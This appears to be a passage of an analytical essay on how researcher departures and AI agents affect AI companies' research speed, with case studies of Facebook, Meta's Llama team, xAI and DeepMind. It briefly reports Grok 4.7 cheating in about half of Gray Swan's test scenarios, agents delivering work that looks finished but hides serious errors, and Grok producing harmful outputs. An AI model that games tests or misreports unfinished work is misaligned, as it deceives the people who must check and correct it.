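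These guesses can be checked against each other with the production function. Ignoring differences in staff quality, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour. With equal weights, its output is 0.8 percent of NormalCorp's if σ is 0.5, 6 percent if σ is 1 and 28 percent if σ is 2, so the guess of "at most a tenth" fits a σ of about 1 or less. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour, which multiplies output by 2, 50 or 650 for the same three values of σ. The guess of twenty therefore fits a σ between 0.5 and 1.

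With σ at 0.5, SlowCorp would make almost no progress, while AutomatedCorp could progress at most twice as fast as NormalCorp. So the harm from losing staff doesn't prove that adding staff would bring a large gain. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with wheat farming, where a hundredth of the usual water greatly reduces the crop but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases it. They doubt that AI research works this way, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and neither people nor compute became useless along the way. Their argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because the largest models grew along with the supply of compute.

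The effect of a departure also depends on how much compute the company has per researcher. With σ at 0.5, the developer in the first example would lose 11 percent of its output if a fifth of its research labour left. A developer with four times as much compute per researcher would lose 17 percent, and one with a quarter as much would lose 5 percent. So the same resignations should do more damage at a company with idle chips than at one where researchers have to wait for them.

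Greenblatt and Lifland concede that people take time to get started, so a week of work may yield less than a fiftieth of what a year yields, and they suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead. They also note that the best researchers may matter far more than typical ones. SlowCorp has lost its best researchers as well as most of its staff, so it is hard to tell which loss slowed its research.

One reader objected that SlowCorp couldn't even finish an ordinary large training run in a week. The reader argued that AI companies developed their methods for a particular balance of people and chips, and that a company that had always had SlowCorp's balance would have automated much more of its experimenting. By the same reasoning, a real company that loses a fifth of its researchers in a month still has routines meant for the old team, so its research should slow most at first and partly recover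 as it reorganises.

The experiment is a poor guide to small losses, though. People can disagree about how much losing 5 percent of its staff would slow a company, even if few would dispute that it would struggle with 1/250th of its labour.

### Scientists who died or lost their posts

If researchers resign because their project is already failing, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the decline to their resignation. To avoid this, economists have studied losses of researchers that were unrelated to how the research was going.

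*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. The decline was largest among co-authors who worked on similar topics, and having worked in the same place mattered less. The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas in their own specialty.

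The damage was greater among inventors. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell linked US tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012 and followed people whose co-inventor on a patent had died young. Eight years after the death, the survivors' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were 15 percent below the expected level, and their earnings were 4 percent below. The losses came mainly from close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues attribute them to the loss of experience working together, which makes a partnership more productive over time and which a survivor has to rebuild with someone new.

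Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss of researchers. After taking power in 1933, the Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including roughly 13 to 18 percent of Germany's university physicists, chemists and mathematicians. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no measurable fall in the output of the scientists who remained in the affected departments, even those who had lost very distinguished colleagues. But the departments' output fell. His *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

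These results conflict less than they seem to. Most people's work benefits a good deal from sharing a project with an excellent scientist, but little from just working nearby. A department that can't hire equally good successors also loses the work the dismissed scientists would have produced.

The studies suggest that an AI company can lose more than a departing researcher's own work. If the researcher has ten close collaborators and each becomes 5 to 8 percent less productive, the company also loses the equivalent of half to four fifths of another researcher. This extra loss may be close to zero for someone who works mostly alone.

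The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI companies. The inventors' losses built up over eight years, and today's AI models would be long obsolete by then. Companies can also assign people new partners, whereas academics have to find their own. On the other hand, researchers who leave for a new employer can recruit their former colleagues, unlike scientists who died.

Waldinger's comparison of lost scientists and bombed buildings is an even weaker guide. German universities under the Nazis drove out much of the talent they would have needed to rebuild their departments, while a rich AI developer can recruit worldwide. Chemists in the 1940s could also do much of their work without anything as costly as a modern data centre. For AI, the cost-share estimate implies that compute and other non-salary inputs make up about two thirds of the cost, so the bombing doesn't show that equipment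 matters little to AI research.

Losing a dominant figure can even help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in these specialties, but other scientists published 8.6 percent more. Many of these other scientists were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited. Before the deaths, outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists' approaches or had been blocked by their allies.

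Something similar could happen inside a company where one research leader decides which ideas get compute. If that person leaves, colleagues may get compute for ideas the leader neglected, and the company's research may speed up. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI companies, but the 2019 study is a reason not to assume that losing the most famous scientist always slows research the most.

### Giving a leaver's work to AI agents

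In all these cases, only people could do the research. A developer that loses someone today can give part of the work to AI agents. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the gain may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

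Results varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when the job was monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent when it was launching one and 25 percent when it was writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that people often have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

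Even so, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. If an engineer like that leaves, an agent may make up for the loss before the company has advertised the job.

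The strongest outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026, METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

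If agents have nearly doubled the pace of progress, they can make up for a lot of resignations. In the equal-weights example, a company that loses a fifth of its research labour produces 11 percent less. If it then became 1.9 times as fast, it would produce 70 percent more than it did before the departures. The departures would still slow its research, because it would produce even more with its full staff.

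Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, and one person's gain may not necessarily speed up the whole company. With equal weights and fixed compute, multiplying labour by 12 would multiply research output by only 1.8 if σ is 0.5, and by 3.5 if σ is 1. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could therefore come from a shortage of compute, from steps that agents can't yet do, or from people overrating their tools.

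AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models), write that models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. They caution that such test questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model. Agents have also struggled with research in which success is hard to measure.

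Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them based on poor or artificial data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. More money would not have solved the problem, since the agents couldn't make good use of what they had. However, the reviewers knew the work came from AI and may have preferred their own approach.

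### The value of human judgement

Agents, then, are good at carrying out experiments and much worse at deciding which ones are worth doing. This changes which departures matter.

Suppose a project takes 90 hours of running experiments and 10 hours of deciding what to try and whether to believe the results, with no overlap. If a fifth of the people who make those decisions leave, the deciding takes 12.5 hours, and the project runs about 2 percent slower. Now suppose that agents can run the experiments in 9 hours. The project then takes 19 hours, more than half of which is deciding. The same departures lengthen it to 21.5 hours, which makes it 12 percent slower.

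The opposite is true of the people who ran the experiments. Before the project used agents, losing a fifth of these people would have slowed it by 18 percent. Afterwards, the same loss would barely slow the project, as long as someone remained to supervise the agents. In this example, automation makes most departures less important but makes losing people with good judgement much more important.

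OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the example fairly well. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, while models helped carry the ideas out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI had warned in an earlier report that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

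Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that human judgement is overrated where results are easy to measure. After he had spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand, an AI agent took one night to find improvements he had missed. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he says that researchers at the big developers trust their intuition too much and should remove themselves from the process wherever they can. He expects agents to do less well where success is harder to measure. Losing an expert in refining a well-understood training method may therefore already slow research less than losing someone who can recognise a promising new one.

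This advantage may not last. Some OpenAI researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months after its predecessor, by talking with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, all of them hard to do without. Only people can do some of these tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. People who can do the remaining tasks are very valuable as long as those tasks hold up everything else, but if AI takes over the last of them, the company can lose its researchers without slowing down.

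How quickly this will happen is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than popular forecasts assume, because real research is messier than a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI was not yet contributing enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating by itself. They estimate that this would require each one-unit improvement on a standard index of model ability to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. For the period since coding agents appeared, they put the increase per unit at roughly 9 percent, and rising.

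Agents also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, though it presumably costs OpenAI less. As this spending grows, salaries become a smaller share of the research budget, so the cost-share rule gives a lower elasticity e. A developer with plenty of chips can then withstand losing researchers more easily than one that must choose between running agents and running experiments.

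Outsiders need better data to follow these changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ and how much of their research spending goes to capital, such as compute, rather than labour. It also notes that fewer human researchers may mean fewer people to check what the AI systems are doing. A departure that no longer slows the company may still remove someone who would have caught a dangerous mistake.

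## What happened at Facebook, Meta and xAI

Unlike the scientists' deaths and dismissals, departures from technology companies are usually related to how the work is going, so a failing project or a reorganisation may explain both the departures and the company's later troubles. Nobody can observe what the company would have done if everyone had stayed, either. Three episodes still offer a rough test: Facebook after its 2018 privacy scandal, the break-up of the team behind Meta's first Llama model, and the exit of every co-founder Elon Musk recruited to xAI.

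### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. In May 2019, CNBC reported that the scandal was hurting Facebook's recruitment. TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year (Report)* gives figures from company recruiters. Among graduates of top universities, the acceptance rate for full-time offers fell from 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent, with Carnegie Mellon University at the bottom of that range. Among software engineers, it fell from 90 percent in late 2016 to about 50 percent in early 2019.

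Facebook called the numbers "totally wrong". Price notes in *Facebook is reportedly having a tough time recruiting* that the company didn't say which numbers were wrong or by how much, and that CNBC's reporter stood by the story. Facebook also pointed out that it had grown by 36 percent in a year. That doesn't contradict CNBC's story, because a company can make up for a lower acceptance rate by sending more offers. To hire 100 engineers, it needs 111 offers if 90 percent accept and 200 if half do. The company still fills the posts, though the extra 89 offers take up recruiters' and interviewers' time and may somewhat lower the quality of hires.

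The figures also don't reliably measure the scandal's effect. The baseline for engineers dates from more than a year before the news broke, so some of the fall may have come earlier and for other reasons. For graduates, CNBC compared the figure for a full school year with the figure in December, partway through the next. Declined offers show that Facebook had trouble recruiting, which is a milder problem than losing existing staff. CNBC's figures don't show how many employees resigned.

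Facebook kept growing, whatever its true acceptance rate was. The table uses the annual results of Facebook (2020) and Meta (2022), the same company, which changed its name in October 2021. The 2020 headcount comes from Facebook's results for that year, and the 2018 headcount is calculated from the 26 percent growth it reported for 2019.

| Year | Revenue | Research and development spending | Staff at year-end |
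|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $55.8 billion | $10.3 billion | about 35,700 |
| 2019 | $70.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 44,942 |
| 2020 | $86.0 billion | $18.4 billion | 58,604 |
| 2021 | $117.9 billion | $24.7 billion | 71,970 |

In three years, revenue and staff both doubled, and research and development spending grew 2.4-fold. Spending may have grown faster than staff because the company had to pay more for each recruit, or because it shifted towards expensive engineers and hardware.

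Users may have reacted more than job applicants did. The analytics firm Mixpanel found that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had dropped by almost 20 percent since April 2018 (Hern, 2019, *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*). Facebook replied that other measures of use were still rising, and it later reported 9 percent more daily users in December 2019 than a year before.

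Facebook still found hiring hard in 2021. Recruiting News Network (2021) describes a leaked internal memo titled "Why Hiring is Hard Right Now", whose author complained of a "major imbalance between supply and demand" and of particular trouble finding engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The author attributed these problems to the company's growth. Facebook was trying to hire more people than the market could supply, which is a different problem from a bad reputation, and its staff still grew by 23 percent that year.

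Research on employers' reputations makes this resilience less surprising. Ma, Sheng and Xie (2023), in *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market*, combined staff reviews from the website Glassdoor with job applications from Dice.com, a site for technology jobs. Glassdoor rounds the ratings it displays, so two employers with nearly the same true score can appear to differ. Ma and colleagues found that the displayed rating affected an employer's ability to attract workers, most strongly for firms that, unlike Facebook, were private, smaller and less established. However, the ratings measure whether staff like working somewhere, and an applicant might admire Facebook's offices and salaries but object to what it did with people's data.

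### Whether Facebook's data practices improved

The clearest changes at Facebook came from the government. Under its settlement with the FTC, which took effect in 2020, the company had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. A $5 billion penalty is enough to explain why managers accepted these terms, though recruiters' complaints may have made them more willing.

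In 2018 Facebook promised to cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person hadn't used the app for 90 days, but in 2023 the FTC alleged that some developers had kept their access until mid-2020. It also alleged that children using Messenger Kids could talk to people their parents hadn't approved, and it cited an independent assessor who had found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The commission proposed barring Meta from making money from under-18s' data. Meta has fought the proceeding, and Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports its argument that a federal court, rather than the FTC, has authority over the company's settlement with the commission.

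If the allegation about apps is right, Facebook continued the practice for about two years longer than it had promised, including the period when graduates were supposedly turning the company down. This is poor support for the idea that a shortage of talent made users safer, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because Facebook was never short of staff.

Later court cases offer little evidence of what changed after 2018, because they mostly concern Facebook's earlier conduct. On 25 September 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, and on 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. The evidence included a 2010 newspaper article by Zuckerberg. Meta says it will appeal. The state's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough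 to move the share price would change the company's behaviour, but the shares rose about 2 percent just after the announcement, according to Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026).

A separate settlement does force changes to Meta's products. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* lists some of them, including a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers and an outside auditor. Meta denied the states' allegations. These measures may reduce harm, but Meta will need engineers to implement them.

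### The Llama team and Meta's recovery

In February 2023, 14 Meta researchers published the paper that introduced Llama, a family of language models that outsiders could download and run. An early count by *The Wall Street Journal* found that six of the 14 had left or were about to, as had eight of the 19 researchers behind OPT, an earlier Meta model, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. By May 2025 only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* Many of the others had joined the French developer Mistral.

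Few of the reported reasons for leaving concern safety. Meta was moving resources from research to a new group that would put generative AI into its products, and it was short of compute. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* reports that leaders from different parts of the business divided the computing power roughly once a month, and that Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's fundamental research laboratory, admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others. A shortage like this could have both slowed Meta's research and driven people away, in which case the departures didn't cause the slowdown.

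Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed people. LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, complained that Meta had entered a customised version in its rankings without making this clear. The two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 points on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while Meta's next major model scored 52.

Meta reorganised its AI staff twice in a few months. In May it split them into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which kept Llama. McKay reports in *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* that the split involved no job cuts. Meta then paid $14.3 billion in a deal with the data company Scale AI, made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, and renamed the whole division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Some of its pay offers reached nine figures.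 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

OpenAI supplied the largest share of the first recruits, followed by Google (Jones, 2025, *Meta’s new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*). Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" but also hinted that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay. Meta therefore shifted part of its shortage of researchers to its rivals, as the labour-market model predicts for a single rich employer, and probably made researchers more expensive to keep everywhere.

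A few recruits left almost at once. The Decoder (2025) reported in August that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had each gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. But The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that Knight was the only active member to have left TBD Lab, the elite team within the division, and that Verma and another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, had never started. In October 2025 Meta laid off about 600 people from the AI division but spared TBD Lab, which suggests that the company was short of a particular kind of researcher rather than of staff in general.

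Its first new model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. It scored 52 points on the Intelligence Index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It was weaker as an agent, scoring 1,427 on a test of office tasks, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. Meta conceded that Muse Spark lagged in coding and long tasks. The Decoder also suggested that Meta's spending on AI infrastructure and specialists might mean fewer other jobs at the company.

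Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed in October. The scores below are from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 58 | 53 |
| Personal Superintelligence Index | 59.1 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| HealthBench Pro, on health questions | 62.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 |

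Muse Wonder Full also led a test of legal work, scoring 13.1 against 8.6 for GPT-6 Astra, and very narrowly led a test of financial analysis. These scores put Meta among the leaders for the first time since the Llama team broke up, although Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, judged Muse Wonder "oversold" and Meta "still solidly behind the frontier". The early testers he quotes were enthusiastic, and one rated the model equal to Claude Opus 5.5. But his later request for opinions drew only two replies overnight, one of which compared the model to Grok 4.7. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Muse Wonder much worse than the latest Claude and ChatGPT models at research and writing. Companies can train models to do well on benchmarks, and Meta had already lost some trust over Llama 4, so opinions like these deserve some weight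 even though they come from few people.

### How long the setback lasted

On the Intelligence Index, Meta took a year after the failure of Llama 4 to reach fourth place and 18 months to reach second. (Scores from April and October aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises its tests. An open version of Muse Spark scored only 39 in October.) Meta's own account gives slightly shorter periods. It says it spent nine months before Muse Spark rebuilding its methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that Meta puts the whole overhaul at 14 months. If the benchmarks can be trusted, 12 to 18 months is a reasonable estimate of the setback. That estimate is too short if Meta was already falling behind before Llama 4, and in Mowshowitz's view the setback isn't over.

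The recovery was very expensive. The Scale AI deal alone cost more than Facebook's entire research and development budget for 2019. Meta also funded the pay packages and Prometheus, the gigawatt-scale data centre where it trained Muse Wonder. But the loss of researchers accounts for only part of this spending. Meta got a stake in Scale AI, and every leading developer was buying chips and bidding for researchers in those years, including those that hadn't lost their best teams.

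A year's delay is far longer than we would expect from the number of people who left. In the earlier calculation, a company that lost a fifth of its researchers and replaced none improved its algorithms about 10 percent more slowly but fell only about two weeks behind in a year, because much of its progress came from growing training compute. The Llama researchers who left numbered 11, in a division that came to employ thousands. Perhaps those 11 knew things their colleagues couldn't quickly relearn, which would fit the studies of close-knit teams of inventors. Or perhaps bad decisions about compute, products and management caused most of the delay, and the departures were a result of them.

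Meta's recovery gives some support to the second explanation. The company changed its leadership, rebuilt its training methods from scratch and hired other people instead of winning back the Llama authors, and within a year it had a competitive model. This suggests that a company with enough money can replace even a celebrated team within one or two generations of models. It hardly shows that talent is unimportant, though, because the new hires were also rare specialists and Meta paid extraordinary sums for them.

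For about a year Meta had no model near the frontier, so the new dangers there came from its rivals, which didn't pause while Meta was behind. Anthropic had already built Mythos by the time Meta released Muse Spark.

After the researchers left, Meta made one change that affected safety. Muse Spark was its first major model that outsiders couldn't download. This gave Meta more control over misuse, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards. The reported motives were commercial, though, and Meta partly reversed the decision by releasing the open version in October. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys*, which covers Muse Wonder, quotes Meta's statement that it trained the models not to share private information without permission and to refuse harmful requests. That statement describes Meta's intention, and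 Llama 4 and Muse Wonder would have to be given the same safety tests to show whether Meta's models had improved.

### The exit of xAI's founders

xAI lost people faster than either Facebook or Meta's Llama team. Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 co-founders, the first of whom left in 2024. By 11 February 2026 six had gone, which Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, describes as half of the founding team (counting Musk as its twelfth member). By the middle of March Fortune (2026) counted nine, along with about a dozen senior engineers. The last two were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator". The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported their exits on 28 March. Five co-founders had left in less than seven weeks.

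xAI lost many people besides its founders. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models have left since February 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab hired some of them. The damage depends on how many people were working on Grok, since 50 would be a third of a team of 150 but only a tenth of a team of 500. Wayt's count includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations. Dismissals are hard to describe as a talent drain, and the company may even have meant them to speed up the work.

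Three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, also announced around the turn of the year that they were leaving.

Musk responded by reorganising xAI. On 11 February he told staff that the company would have four divisions, covering the Grok chatbot, coding, video and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." A month later Guodong Zhang, the co-founder in charge of image generation, also left. Musk admitted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

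### Grok after the departures

There are signs that xAI's work suffered. Fortune reported in March that the loss of talent had stalled Macrohard, which it called the company's biggest AI bet. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis had briefly ranked Grok 4 first on its index. By October 2026 xAI wasn't among the companies Meta measured Muse Wonder against, and Digital Trends named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies that had been leading the race. Being left out of a press release is weak evidence, but Meta would probably have included xAI if it had the best model.

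xAI did keep working. It had released Grok 4.7 by October, some months after the last co-founder left, so the departures slowed the company at most. This was a case where the slowdown should have been large. xAI had built one of the world's biggest AI data centres, and resignations should do more damage at a company with chips to spare. Musk says he merged xAI with SpaceX in order to put data centres in orbit, which he considers the cheapest way to get more computing power. Whether more chips can make up for fewer researchers is still unclear.

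Grok's worst known safety failures began before most of the departures. In July 2025, with most of the co-founders still at xAI, Grok praised Hitler in posts on Musk's social network X. Around New Year 2026, users got it to produce sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. Having talented founders had not kept xAI from causing harm. The company could have prevented the images without a talented founder by restricting its existing image tool, which depends more on a manager's willingness than on research.

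In December 2026, more than eight months after xAI's last co-founder left, Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of the test scenarios. But Gray Swan hasn't run the same scenarios on a Grok model from 2025, so the figure can't show whether the departures made Grok worse.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, xAI's score fell from 1.23 in July 2025 to 0.65 in July 2026, while Meta's rose from 1.06 to 1.32. This is weak evidence that xAI became less careful after losing its staff or that Meta became more careful after replacing staff, because xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey and the institute had changed its indicators.

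The reasons people gave for leaving xAI don't point to safety either. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* notes that the two co-founders who left in February, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, spoke warmly of the company, and Ba thanked Musk for bringing the team together. The merger with SpaceX had created a company worth $1.25 trillion, and eWeek expected more founders to leave and cash in their stock options. Musk said he had reorganised xAI "to improve speed of execution". On his account, the departures resulted from slow progress and didn't cause it.

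### Separating the drain from its causes

Cause and effect may also be reversed at Meta, where the biggest reorganisation came after Llama 4 had failed. At both companies, new managers, priorities and computing power arrived within months of the departures. Separating the effects of these influences statistically would require data from many such companies, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

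Companies also tend to reorganise when things are at their worst. Some would have recovered anyway, so a before-and-after comparison overstates what the new team achieved. It can also overstate how much the old team mattered, because a group that has just produced a famous model is likely to look less impressive next time even if nobody leaves.

Facebook's case has the opposite weakness, because a real effect could be too small to see. Suppose its staff would have grown by 30 percent in 2019 without the scandal, instead of 26. Facebook would then have ended the year with about 1,400 fewer people, or 3 percent, than it would have had otherwise. With equal weights on people and compute, its research would have been about 1.5 percent slower. Nobody could find an effect of that size in the annual results of a company whose revenue was growing by 27 percent.

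A better test would compare teams within one company that lost different numbers of people for reasons unrelated to their progress, such as expired visas or a partner's move to another city. The company would know how much compute each team had and when each reached its goals. It could also check whether the teams that lost more people shipped more or fewer faults. This question matters most for safety, and it is the one on which all three episodes offer the least evidence.

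## Where departing researchers go

Many of the researchers who left Meta's Llama team joined Mistral, and Meta later hired people who had left xAI. If most departing researchers join another developer, a talent drain mainly moves capabilities work between companies, which cancels much of the benefit of slowing the company they left. The most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from firms that piece together people's careers from public information.

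### Who hires from Google DeepMind

In August 2026 one of these firms, Zeki Data, analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25 percent of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki, a commercial company, advertises its records as the most accurate of their kind (Zeki Data, 2025), but outsiders can't easily check that claim.

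By these figures, 60 percent of those who left joined one of three companies that build very large models. Nolan does not break down the other 40 percent, but some of them probably joined AI developers too. DeepMind staff described aggressive recruitment by Microsoft, and Zeki named Mistral as one of the companies that gained most from DeepMind's decline in Europe. At most 40 percent of those who left therefore stopped building AI, and the share is probably much lower.

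In the earlier labour-market example, the field shrinks by about 0.67 researchers for each one who leaves it for good. At that rate, 100 departures from DeepMind would have shrunk the field by about 27 researchers if all 40 of the others had left AI for good, and by about 7 if only 10 had.

Google reportedly delays some of these moves through contract clauses that bar some DeepMind researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, during which they receive their normal salary but have no work to do (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Google presumably wants to protect its secrets, but the clauses also keep skilled people out of AI research for up to a year. During that time, their absence slows the field more than the move itself does.

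### Losing famous people while growing

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's work on its Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his start-up, Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Within days, John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, soon followed.

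On 5 August another four senior researchers left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. They were Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google and was chief scientist of its AI unit. The group included both of Gemini's co-leads (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). On the same day Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over.

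Even so, DeepMind was hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one it lost. The table gives Zeki's figures, as Nolan reports them.

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | April to June 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | July to September 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
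| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind has only one growth rate because each rate is an average over several years. Its latest ratio is more recent than its rivals', so the comparison is unfair to DeepMind if their ratios have also fallen since 2025.

The ratios depend on how many people a company hires as well as how likely its staff are to leave. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year, but one hires 200 and the other hires 1,500, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 15 to 1, although their staff are equally likely to leave. DeepMind's ratio could therefore have fallen because more people left, because it hired fewer, or both.

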